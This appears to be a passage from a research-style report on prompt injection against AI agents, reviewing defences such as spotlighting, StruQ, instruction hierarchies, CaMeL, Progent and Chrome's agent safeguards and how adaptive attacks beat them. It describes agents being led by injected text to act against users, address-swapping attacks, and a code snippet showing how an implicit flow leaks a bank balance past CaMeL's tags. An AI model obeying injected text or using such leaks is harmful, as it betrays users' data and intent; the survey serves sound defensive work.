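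On 19 May, Willison (2023) reported the first working demonstration he had seen of a web page making ChatGPT leak a user's private email. Google nevertheless connected its chatbot Bard to Gmail, Docs and Drive that September (Albergotti, 2023).

Companies could patch particular leaks. *Bing Chat*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes one that the blogger reported to Microsoft on 8 April 2023. Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had fixed the problem, apparently in part by allowing Bing Chat to load images only from a few trusted addresses. This blocks one way to leak data, but it doesn't stop a model from following injected instructions.

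### Why models follow instructions in data

Applications label the parts of a model's input as system messages from the developer, user messages, or tool output from a web page, email or other source. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label. A model can learn to treat text differently depending on its label, but nothing in the model's design forces it to.

Training also encourages models to act on whatever instructions they receive. A newly trained model only continues text, so developers train it further to carry out requests, a stage called instruction tuning. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), which proposed one of the main defences, describes this stage as a core contributor to prompt injection. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, explains that injected text competes with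 the developer's instructions for attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input affects the next token.

The telephone network once had a similar flaw. It sent control signals down the same line as callers' voices, and a 2600 Hz tone meant the caller had hung up. People learned to make free calls by playing the tone into the handset, sometimes with a toy whistle from a cereal box. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) describes the same separation as desirable for language models but not straightforward to achieve with current designs.

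Wording alone doesn't reveal an attack either. A request to transfer fifty dollars is harmless if the user makes it, but may be theft if it appears in a document the user wanted summarised. An agent also can't ignore every instruction it reads, because people ask agents to do things like follow the steps in a configuration file.

### Marking untrusted text

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to obey the document it is about to read. Hines and colleagues found that this made almost no difference with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their own method, spotlighting, also changes how the document looks. One version puts a symbol before and after the text. Another, called datamarking, replaces the spaces with a symbol, so "add the blue mug" becomes "add^the^blue^mug". A third converts the text to base64, a standard encoding that more capable models can read. In each case, the developer's instructions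 explain the change and tell the model not to obey text in that form.

The researchers tested this on 1,000 documents containing instructions to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. Without any defence, the attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo more than half the time. Marking the start and end of the document with symbols roughly halved that rate. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% for summarising the document and 8% for answering questions about it. Base64 cut the rates to 0% and 1.8%, but it made GPT-3.5 Turbo worse at ordinary tasks, so the researchers recommended it only for stronger models such as GPT-4.

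These reductions are large, but every document contained a variation on the same simple attack. The researchers assumed that attackers would learn which marker a developer used, so they suggested choosing a new one at random each time. Five characters from a set of 30 give about 24 million (30⁵) possible markers. That makes a marker very hard to forge, but the model may still follow an instruction that is correctly marked as untrusted.

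Hines and colleagues said they did not clearly understand why spotlighting worked. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) offers an explanation, based on tests in which Google's model summarised emails with a marker inserted every eight characters. The marker helped mainly by breaking up the tokens in the attacker's key phrases. If that is the main effect, spotlighting works more by garbling certain attacks than by teaching a model which text to distrust.

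### Separating instructions from data

StruQ, developed at the University of California, Berkeley, is closer to the remedy Willison wanted. An application supplies its instruction and the data separately. An ordinary program called the front end joins them with a separator made of reserved tokens and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, so an attacker cannot fake the boundary.

The other half of StruQ is a model trained to use that boundary. Chen and colleagues started with models that had not yet been instruction-tuned. They trained them on normal requests and on requests with an extra instruction hidden in the data, which the correct answer ignored. In tests on two open models, Llama and Mistral, every kind of handwritten attack succeeded less than 2% of the time. Automated attacks succeeded more often. On Llama, StruQ cut one automated attack's success rate from 97% to 9%,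 but another's only from 97% to 58%. The researchers said StruQ was not yet fully secure.

Only the front end is structural. It guarantees that the data contains no separator, whatever the attacker writes. But the model has only learned a tendency to ignore instructions after the separator, and an attacker can look for the exceptions.

### Training an order of priority

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI extended the idea to several levels in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. System messages have the highest priority, followed by user messages, the model's own earlier output and finally tool output. A model should follow a lower-priority instruction only if it is consistent with the higher-priority ones. In the T-shirt example, the review that recommends a blue mug arrives as tool output, so the agent should ignore it.

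For training examples with compatible instructions, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, put the parts at different priority levels, and trained the model to produce the whole poem. For examples with conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority one. They also trained a second model to plant instructions in search results, then trained the first to answer as if those instructions weren't there.

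In tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, this improved resistance to attacks by up to 63%. Resistance also improved by up to 34% against kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of the training, including injections through tools other than the browser. The model became more likely to refuse harmless requests in two tests built to resemble attacks. For simplicity, the training taught the model to ignore every instruction found on a web page, which would be too strict for many agents. Wallace and colleagues thought their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks".

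OpenAI used the method in GPT-4o mini, according to Chen and colleagues. It has since become common practice, and *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes model providers training their models to follow an instruction hierarchy. Researchers are still refining the method. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends it to five levels and penalises violations at the top levels more heavily.

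### Detecting attacks

Developers can also put a classifier in front of the main model without changing it. Most of these classifiers are small language models trained on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks. They are easy to add, but their training examples can only cover attacks that someone has already thought of. A list of dangerous websites is an even weaker filter because, as Lawrence points out in text/plain, an injection can sit in a comment or advert on a reputable site.

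Two other detectors look for the effect of an attack instead of its wording. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret word to repeat, along with the untrusted text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably changed the model's task. The Data Sentinel paper reports that the detector missed almost no attacks. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent tries to send the same email both times, for example, the instruction to send it probably came from an attacker.

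### What happened when attackers adapted

The attacks in these tests were mostly fixed lists or general-purpose programs. A real attacker can study a defence and change tactics when something fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against such adaptive attacks. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to produce prohibited content. For most of the 12, the attack success rate originally reported was near zero. Under adaptive attack, it was above 90% for most of them.

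The table shows results for agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, performing simulated office and travel tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. The fixed attack is the benchmark's standard one. The adaptive attack is an automated search with up to 800 tries per scenario. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and the four entries below it are classifiers.

| Defence | Tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median tries before success |
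|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but agents using it completed only about half as many tasks as agents with no defence. It also blocked a lot of harmless text. MELON and PIGuard both looked perfect against the fixed attack, which shows that this test provided little information.

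Training did no better. The adaptive attack on StruQ succeeded in every case tested. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate against Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injection, from 2% on the benchmark's fixed attacks to 96%. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker could make the model perform a different task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

The researchers did not test the instruction hierarchy separately, but they tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, which may have benefited from similar training. The fixed attack never worked on it. Spotlighting did help here, lowering the adaptive attack's success rate from 75% of scenarios with no added defence to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expected that an attacker with more tries could raise these rates too. They left out designs in which an agent settles its plan before it reads untrusted text, because most of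 the attacks in their scenarios would have been certain to fail against them.

People were better attackers than the automated search. More than 500 took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every defence and model they faced. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, since hundreds of them could attempt a scenario and the search had only one run at each. The best individual to try all 29 succeeded in 75%.

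### The comparison with coarser clocks

Model-level defences resemble the clock changes that browser makers rushed out in January 2018. Both were quick to ship because they left the basic design alone. A developer can add spotlighting by editing a prompt, or put a classifier in front of an existing agent. Both also worked against the simplest attacks but failed against attackers who had time to study them. Spectre attackers overcame coarse clocks by repeating an operation until the difference was large enough to measure. An attacker targeting a language model can keep rewording an injection until one version works. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time, and an attacker who learns from failures should do better.

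Browser engineers could calculate how many repetitions an attack would need with a clock of a given precision. Nobody has an equivalent formula for language models, so a low success rate in a test does not limit what the next attacker can achieve. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) notes that one poisoned page can affect every user whose agent reads it. An attacker can therefore reach more users without extra effort. With a 1% success rate and 10,000 such users, about 100 would be victims.

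Defenders can reply that making attacks harder is still worthwhile, because few attackers have the skill or resources of these researchers. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, and recommend classifiers as a useful but limited way to block unsophisticated attacks. They tested whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They assumed attackers had plenty of computing power, and gave the automated search access to the classifiers' confidence scores. Someone who emails an injection to a stranger's agent usually gets no such feedback, but could practise on their own account first.

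The study contains some evidence about how much effort attacks take. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of tries before a success rose from 13 with no defence to 46 with PIGuard, the largest increase in the table. Needing 46 tries is little obstacle to an automated attack. The competition results were more mixed. MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4% for one version of Gemini, which would discourage many people. For another version, the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7% with spotlighting, possibly because different people attempted the two challenges.

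The reply is stronger for Spectre than for prompt injection. Spectre attacks were already hard to carry out, so even a modest extra obstacle may have deterred criminals. Greshake and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that prompt injection takes little technical skill or money. Even if it came to require several times as much of both, it could still be worth trying.

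## 2023 to 2026: designs that keep untrusted text from steering the agent

While some developers were training models to ignore injected instructions, other researchers assumed that a model would sometimes obey them and, from April 2023, looked for ways to design agents so that obeying would do little harm. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in March 2025. It stopped every attack of the kinds it covers on one benchmark and still completed most of the tasks, but it completed no tasks on a later benchmark where agents have to work out their next step from what they have just read.

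### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) starts from the rule that once a model has read untrusted text, it should not be able to take any action an attacker could abuse. If the model also handles private data, it should not produce links or images, because a web address can carry data to an attacker's server. An assistant that followed this rule could do very little, so Willison divides the work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, carries out actions and passes information between the models.

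The privileged model receives variable names from the controller instead of their contents. Suppose the user asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as `$VAR2` and shows it to the user. If the email contains an instruction to delete her inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot delete anything.

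Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. Even without such a mistake, the quarantined model's output can deceive the user. A summary altered by injected instructions might persuade her to paste scrambled text that could contain her private data into a website.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025), the paper that introduced CaMeL, describes another gap. In its example, a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain both Bob's email address and the name of the document. The privileged model plans the steps without reading the notes, so an attacker who can edit the notes can't add a step but can replace Bob's address with their own. The quarantined model then extracts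 the attacker's address, and the controller sends the document there.

### How CaMeL handles the request

CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a record of where every value came from. Based on the description by Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, it would handle Bob's document like this:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and nothing else. It writes a program in a restricted version of the Python programming language, along these lines:

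```
notes = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
name = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(address, document)
```

2. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the notes and tags them as coming from a source that other people can edit.
3. The interpreter gives the notes to the quarantined model, which returns the document's name and Bob's address. The program can require an answer in a set form, such as an email address.
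4. The interpreter gives both answers the same tag as the notes, because it derived them from the notes. The designers call these tags capabilities. They can also record who may read a piece of data.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. The policy might let the agent read notes at any time but send email only to addresses the user trusts. For any other address, the interpreter can ask the user to approve the message.

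Suppose the attacker adds a line to the notes telling the agent to forward the user's inbox to him. The attack fails because the program has already been written and has no such step. The dual-model pattern also stops this attack. But if he instead replaces Bob's address in the notes with his own, the dual-model pattern would send him the email. The interpreter holds the email until the user approves it, because the address came from the notes and she has never marked it as trusted.

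The attacker can still change which document is named in the notes. If Bob asked for the agenda but the notes now list the draft budget instead, the program fetches the budget and sends it to Bob's real address, which the policy allows. A stricter policy could block any file Bob doesn't have permission to read. But if he has permission to read both, nothing in the tags shows that the notes are false.

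CaMeL's designers don't regard prompt injection as fully solved. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and a user who receives too many approval requests may start to accept them all. Willison was enthusiastic about CaMeL because it was the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, but he was nervous about asking ordinary users to think about policies. He had worked on application security for two decades and still hadn't fully figured out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service.

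### Labels, rules and narrower agents

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues described in May 2025, also combines two models with information-flow control. It labels each piece of data by how trustworthy and how secret it is, and ordinary code checks the labels before a tool call. This resembles a rule Kenneth Biba published in 1977, under which a program that reads untrustworthy data becomes untrustworthy itself and can no longer authorise sensitive actions. CaMeL's privileged model writes a new program for each request, but FIDES always uses the same basic loop, which made it possible to prove a security theorem about that loop. CaMeL has no comparable proof. FIDES still depends on correct labels, and if a developer forgets to label a source, it treats that source's data as trusted.

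Progent, from April 2025, leaves out the tracking. It applies rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. A language model writes the rules for each request, and ordinary code enforces them. Developers can put Progent between an existing agent and its tools without changing the agent, while CaMeL requires them to rewrite it. But Progent can't check where a value came from. In Bob's case the request doesn't include his address, so the rules must either allow any address or change after the agent has read the notes. By default, a model can update the rules based on what the tools return, which gives an attacker a chance to influence the rules.

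*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025), a guide for people who build agents, argues chiefly that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models (quoted in Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*). It recommends deliberately limiting agents so that they can't perform arbitrary tasks, and applies this advice to ten cases, from simple assistants for operating a computer to software engineering agents. CaMeL allows a wider range of tasks, because its privileged model can write a program for whatever the user requests.

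### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

The designers of CaMeL and Progent each tested their own system on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and team messaging. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) collects the results. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an agent without it. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. The paper gives no headline figure for FIDES.

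Other groups have since run similar tests. Narisetty and colleagues ran Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder benchmark and tested ten defences on it. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran several older defences on newer models to compare them with its own.

| Defence | Benchmark and model | Tasks completed, without and with the defence | Successful attacks, without and with the defence | Tested by |
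|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, o3 | 84% and 77% | Not given, and none of the kinds CaMeL covers | Its designers |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Luna | 74% and 57% | 100% and 36% | Li and colleagues, *PACE* |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53% and 0% | 38% and 0% | Li and colleagues, *AgentDyn* |
| Progent | AgentDojo, Qwen2.5-7B | 45% and 27% | 26% and 4% | Narisetty and colleagues |
| Progent | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53% and 7% | 38% and 2% | Li and colleagues, *AgentDyn* |
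| FIDES | WASP (web tasks), GPT-5.6 Luna | 87% and 60% | 5% and 24% | Li and colleagues, *PACE* |

Some groups counted completed tasks during attacks and others counted them when there were no attacks, so the figures are best compared within a row. The *PACE* attack rates are for the set of attacks that succeeded most often.

*PACE* reports that CaMeL let through 36% of attacks, although its designers had reported none, and that agents with FIDES fell for more attacks than agents without it. A structural defence should not make an agent easier to attack, so these results probably reflect how the defences were set up for the new tests more than the designs themselves. The researchers also had a rival defence to promote. Still, companies adopting these defences would also have to set them up for their own tools, and CaMeL's guarantee depends on someone writing the right policies.

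Estimates of how much computation Progent adds disagree even more. Narisetty and colleagues found that it made about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task, because a model writes the rules and then reconsiders them after each tool call. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, Wang and colleagues found that agents with Progent took 21% less time than agents without a defence and used 4% more input tokens. They attributed the saved time to Progent refusing requests early; agents with Progent completed fewer than 30% of their tasks. The small increase in tokens suggests that Wang and colleagues may also have run Progent without updating the rules after each tool call.

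### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

The zeros in CaMeL's AgentDyn row come from tasks that require steps the user didn't mention. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy something. The checkout page tells the agent to log in first, and the shop then emails a one-time code that the agent must find and enter. A program written from the user's request alone has no steps for any of this. Ordinary websites and emails are full of such instructions, and most of them are harmless.

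Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it reads. On the other 91, a defence can look secure and useful by making the agent stick to its first plan. AgentDyn has 60 tasks, covering shopping, managing code on GitHub and everyday errands. All of them require the agent to replan as it works, and each includes at least one helpful instruction from somebody other than the user. They take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's.

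With CaMeL, none of the four models in the main comparison completed any AgentDyn tasks. Progent can change its rules during a task, but with it GPT-4o completed only 7% of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 25%. Without a defence, the same models completed between 52% and 60%. Agents in AgentDyn have about 33 tools to choose from, and Progent's model often set the wrong permissions. Over a long task, these mistakes accumulated until nearly every useful tool was blocked.

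The test put CaMeL at a disadvantage. CaMeL normally asks the user for confirmation in doubtful cases, but the test told agents to finish their tasks without asking. CaMeL also needs detailed policies for each new set of tools, and *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) left it out of its own AgentDyn tests for that reason. Better policies and a cooperative user would probably have raised CaMeL's score above zero, but its program would still have lacked the steps that nobody could foresee.

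Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of the 41 defences they surveyed, including many model-level ones, can't handle tasks in which the user tells the agent to act on what it finds. For example, a user might ask her agent to check an email and put any meeting it proposes in her calendar. The agent can't do this unless the email influences its actions. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the field. The usual answer is to ask the user to approve the action, which brings back the problem of people approving everything.

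Li and colleagues concluded from AgentDyn that training might be the more practical approach. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, completed 55% of the tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 9% of the time. But those were standard attacks written in advance, and Nasr and colleagues had already beaten the same model with adaptive ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their attacks, which makes AgentDyn much better evidence about a model's usefulness than about its security.

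### Attackers who adapt to the design

Until 2026, researchers had tested these systems mainly with fixed attacks, the method that had made many model-level defences look strong. Narisetty and colleagues tested whether Progent would fail as those defences had, by attacking the language model that updates its rules. Their injected text described the harmful action as routine, necessary and already authorised, so that the model would allow it.

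The disguised attack succeeded 2.6% of the time on average, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. The researchers suspected that the milder wording had made the agent itself less likely to obey. They used one attack template, one weak model and eight user tasks from each of three groups, so the result shows only that this disguise failed. They also work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle.

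*AutoDojo* used a stronger attack, in which a language model looks at which earlier injections succeeded, guesses what kind of defence is in place and writes a better injection, with six attempts for each target. The attack worked in 52.4% of cases against an undefended agent running GPT-4o-mini, and in 7.7% with Progent. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models.

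Ma and colleagues then sorted the tasks by how much the user left open. With no defence, the standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 43.3% of the time when the request contained everything the agent needed. The figure rose to 63.9% when some detail had to come from a document, as in "pay the bill in this file", and to 87.5% when the user told the agent to do whatever a to-do list said. Progent kept attacks at or below 11% in all three groups. On many of the most open requests, it allowed only tools that read data. This stopped the agent from carrying out an attacker's instructions, but presumably also from carrying out the user's list. The most open group had only four tasks, so its percentages are imprecise.

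False values are harder to stop. On AgentPI, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues built to test them, Progent blocked nearly every attempt to make the agent use a different tool. It did little better than no defence when the attacker kept the same tool but changed an account number, invented a fact that made the agent follow the wrong branch of an "if" instruction, or interfered with a price comparison. Each of these attacks ends in a call that the rules allow. CaMeL's tags could catch the changed account number, because the policy can require the number to come from a trusted source. An invented fact is more like the changed document name in Bob's notes.

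### Leaks inside the interpreter

CaMeL can protect private data only if its interpreter tags every value correctly. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies two ways for information to escape without a tag.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a customer's bank balance is above some amount. CaMeL blocks a program that emails him if the balance is high, because the decision to send the email depends on private data. A roundabout version gets past the check:

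```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > amount: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(attacker, "rich")
```

If the balance is high, the third line sets `tmp` to False and the interpreter tags it as private. The program then skips the assignment in the fourth line, so `rich` keeps its value of True and its public tag, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, `rich` becomes False and the program sends no email. The attacker can therefore tell whether the balance is high by whether the email arrives. The interpreter tags a value only when the program changes it, so it misses the information revealed by a skipped assignment. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s.

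The other leak is outside the interpreter. An ordinary loop restarts the program if an attempt fails, and nothing tracks the information that passes through that loop. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A single bit matters little, but an attacker who can cause repeated attempts can collect the whole secret, which would take about 20 attempts for a six-digit code.

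These leaks are harder to exploit than they look because the privileged model writes the program without reading untrusted text. An attacker would normally have to trick the user into pasting the attacker's instructions into a request, or find an exploitable pattern in a program the model wrote without the attacker's influence. CaMeL's designers had also reported side channels, including one in which the attacker deliberately causes an error. Chrome's Site Isolation similarly left some timing leaks open.

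FIDES's designers chose to leave some gaps. It doesn't track secrets through decisions that depend on data. It also has an option to let through answers with few possible values, such as yes or no, on the grounds that they can carry little information. The designers left that option off in their tests. Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer can't tell afterwards whether such an answer was harmless or a leak.

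Their own answer is LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. They proved, with a computer checking every step, that untrusted or secret data can't affect what the labels are meant to protect, except for what someone can learn from whether a program finishes. The checked code also runs the agent. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off.

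Turning those checks on halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed, a much larger drop than the fall from 84% to 77% across all of AgentDojo. The type of task may explain the difference. Ma and colleagues counted 11 banking tasks, out of 16, that take an amount, a recipient or some other detail from a bill, a message or the account's history. A policy that treats outside data as untrusted will often block a payment the user wanted.

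### Designs that let the text have some influence

Several newer designs try to avoid this by judging each action just before it happens instead of fixing the plan in advance. ROPE, which Ma and colleagues also developed, records where each sensitive detail of a tool call came from and blocks the call if the detail came from untrusted content and not from the user. It lowered the task completion rate on AgentDojo by at most seven percentage points. On AgentDyn, it was the only one of the more secure defences they tested that didn't lose a large share of its usefulness.

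PACE compares the effects of each call with what the user's request authorises. With GPT-5.6 Luna on AgentDyn, it stopped every attack and completed 73.6% of tasks, compared with 74.8% without a defence. An automated search for new attacks then failed on all 30 targets it tried. But on a smaller set of AgentDyn tasks used to compare the system's parts, task completion fell from 66.7% to 33.3%.

*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proposes allowing an action only if everyone whose text influenced it has permission to perform it. In the paper's example, Ava tells an agent to update a customer's record with a status from Ben's report. The agent may do so only if both Ava and Ben have permission to change that record. If a stranger's web page had influenced the update, the agent would have to refuse, because the stranger has no permission. The rule uses access lists that organisations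 already keep, so nobody needs to write new policies. It depends on the system recording every influence correctly, and the paper makes no claim about how many tasks an agent could still complete.

ROPE and PACE are the most hopeful signs that a structural defence can handle open-ended tasks. But nearly all the evidence so far comes from their designers, and CaMeL's results also looked much better before an independent group wrote harder tasks.

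### The cost compared with Chrome's

Site Isolation made Chrome use 9 to 13% more memory on desktop and slowed page loads by about 2% at most. CaMeL nearly tripled the tokens an agent used, according to its designers' figures. Tokens cost money and take time to process, so users or companies would notice the increase, although CaMeL's quarantined model can be smaller and cheaper than the one that writes the program.

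The lost tasks are a bigger obstacle than the token costs. Site Isolation broke very few websites, whereas CaMeL completed about 8% fewer tasks than an undefended agent even on AgentDojo, a benchmark that suits it. In that respect, CaMeL is closer to Gazelle, a research browser designed to put security ahead of compatibility, than to the version of Chrome that Google released. Cheaper computing will reduce CaMeL's token costs, but an agent still won't be able to finish a purchase if its program has no step for entering the code in the shop's email.

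## December 2025 to December 2026: what agent makers have shipped

On 8 December 2025 Google described how Chrome would contain its AI agent, and released it seven weeks later. Chrome limits the origins where the agent can act, and a second model that never reads web pages can veto the agent's actions. Early in 2026, researchers who tested seven agentic browsers got OpenAI's Atlas to carry data from one site to another. Three other agents, including Chrome's, had the access needed for the same attack. People still adopted agents quickly, and by late October more than ten million had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal assistant.

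### A second model with a veto

CaMeL writes its program before it reads anything, so it gets stuck when a shop emails a login code. Chrome's agent can change its plan as it works, because its main model, the planner, reads each page before choosing the next action. Parker accepts that this leaves the planner inherently vulnerable to prompt injection. Google trains the model on known attacks and marks web content with spotlighting, and it has added other layers of defence for when those fail.

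One of these is the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that checks each action before Chrome carries it out. Suppose the user has asked for a white T-shirt, and text in a review leads the planner to propose adding a blue mug to the basket. The critic receives the user's goal and the proposed action, but never the text of the page. Adding a mug doesn't help to buy a T-shirt, so the critic should veto it. The planner then receives feedback and tries another way to continue. After repeated failures, it can hand the task back to the user.

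Because the critic doesn't see page text, an attacker can't give it instructions in a review. The attacker may still influence it through the planner, which reads the review and proposes actions. If false reviews lead the planner to choose an overpriced white T-shirt, the critic will probably approve the proposal because it matches the user's request.

The critic's limited information could also hinder legitimate tasks. When the shop emails a code, the planner has to propose opening the user's webmail. A critic that hasn't read the shop's page may not recognize this as a step in buying a T-shirt.

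### Limits on where the agent can act

Site Isolation keeps a bank's data out of the process that runs a hostile advert. An agent that can use every open site could undo this by reading the bank's page and typing what it finds into the attacker's page. Chrome's design therefore has two lists of origins for each task, which Google calls Agent Origin Sets. The agent can read pages from origins on the read-only list, and can also click and type on pages from origins on the read-writable list.

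Parker gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients from a recipe site and fills a shopping basket on another site. The recipe site could go on the read-only list and the shop on the read-writable one. If someone left a comment under the recipe telling the agent to post the user's home address as a reply, Chrome would not let the agent type on the recipe site.

Chrome can also withhold content from the planner. If the recipe page contains an advert from an origin on neither list, the planner never receives the advert, so instructions hidden in it have no effect.

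The planner can propose an origin for the lists, but the gating function has to approve it as relevant. Like the critic, the gating function receives no page text. Web addresses need another check, because an agent could leak the user's bank balance by opening an address on the attacker's server that ends in that number. Chrome's design restricts the planner to addresses that are already publicly known.

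### What code enforces and what a model decides

| Part of Chrome's design | Enforced by code | Left to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | It receives no page text | Whether an action serves the user's goal |
| Origin lists | The agent can't act on an unlisted origin | Which origins are relevant |
| Addresses the planner writes | They must be known and public | Nothing |
| Sensitive sites, such as banks | Chrome checks a list and asks the user first | Nothing |
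| Saved passwords | The model has no direct access to them | Nothing described |
| Payments and messages | Little described | Recognising that a step needs the user's approval |
| Injection classifier | Chrome blocks actions based on flagged content | Whether a page contains an attack |

Parker counts the critic, the origin limits and the user confirmations as structural defences. They can still work when an attacker has fooled the planner, but several depend on another model making the right decision. Site Isolation does not, because Chrome works out a page's site from its address by an exact rule. No such rule determines whether a site is relevant to buying a T-shirt. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), security researchers at the University of Washington, raised this point in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. They found it unclear how Chrome determines relevance and how well the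 decision would withstand malicious input.

The safeguard on payments also depends on a model. Parker wrote that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, a message or another consequential step, and that Google was still working on borderline cases. In August Berschadski described the safeguard more firmly, saying that Chrome enforces a stop before a contract, a financial transaction or a mass email. A model still has to recognise that a button on an unfamiliar website completes a purchase.

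### The first version and later changes

Google began with a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable list. Parker said it was hard to strike the right balance without seeing how the limits affected people's tasks. With only one list, Chrome can't mark the recipe site as read-only for the agent.

As of 16 January 2026, Google had not released the agent even to preview users, according to Bawa's *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (2026). Google launched it as auto browse on 28 January, thirty-five months after Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported that testers had used the agent to schedule appointments and fill in tedious forms.

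*Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reports that by April Google's engineers were adjusting the defences in response to real use and had built more collections of attacks to test them. Google also runs an automated system that generates malicious websites and tries to derail the agent. It prioritises attacks that could reach many people, such as those in adverts and social media posts, and those that could cause lasting harm. Outside researchers can earn up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach.

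It is unclear whether Google has added the read-only list. Berschadski described the critic and the origin limits in August without mentioning a separate list for reading. He also described some controls for companies. Chrome can block an agent from sending confidential data to public language models, and an agent can't open anything its user isn't authorised to see. The second rule does little against prompt injection, because an attacker who takes over an agent wants the data its user can already access.

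In a settings file from Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, limits on moving between origins are on by default, and so is asking the user before the agent opens a sensitive site. But a setting named "confirm navigation to new origins" is off. If it controls the relevance check that Parker described, that check was not on by default in this version of the code. Google can change such settings remotely, so users' browsers may have behaved differently.

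The file also shows that Chrome applies these limits to origins rather than whole sites. Chrome's developers used sites for Site Isolation to keep old web pages working. An agent has no such pages to support, so Google can use the stricter unit from the start.

Google was still proposing new limits in November, when Qué!'s *Google le pone correa a los agentes IA de Chrome* (2026) reported its proposal for restricted sessions and permissions. Agents would need authorisation before they browse, click or run scripts.

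### How other companies' agents compare

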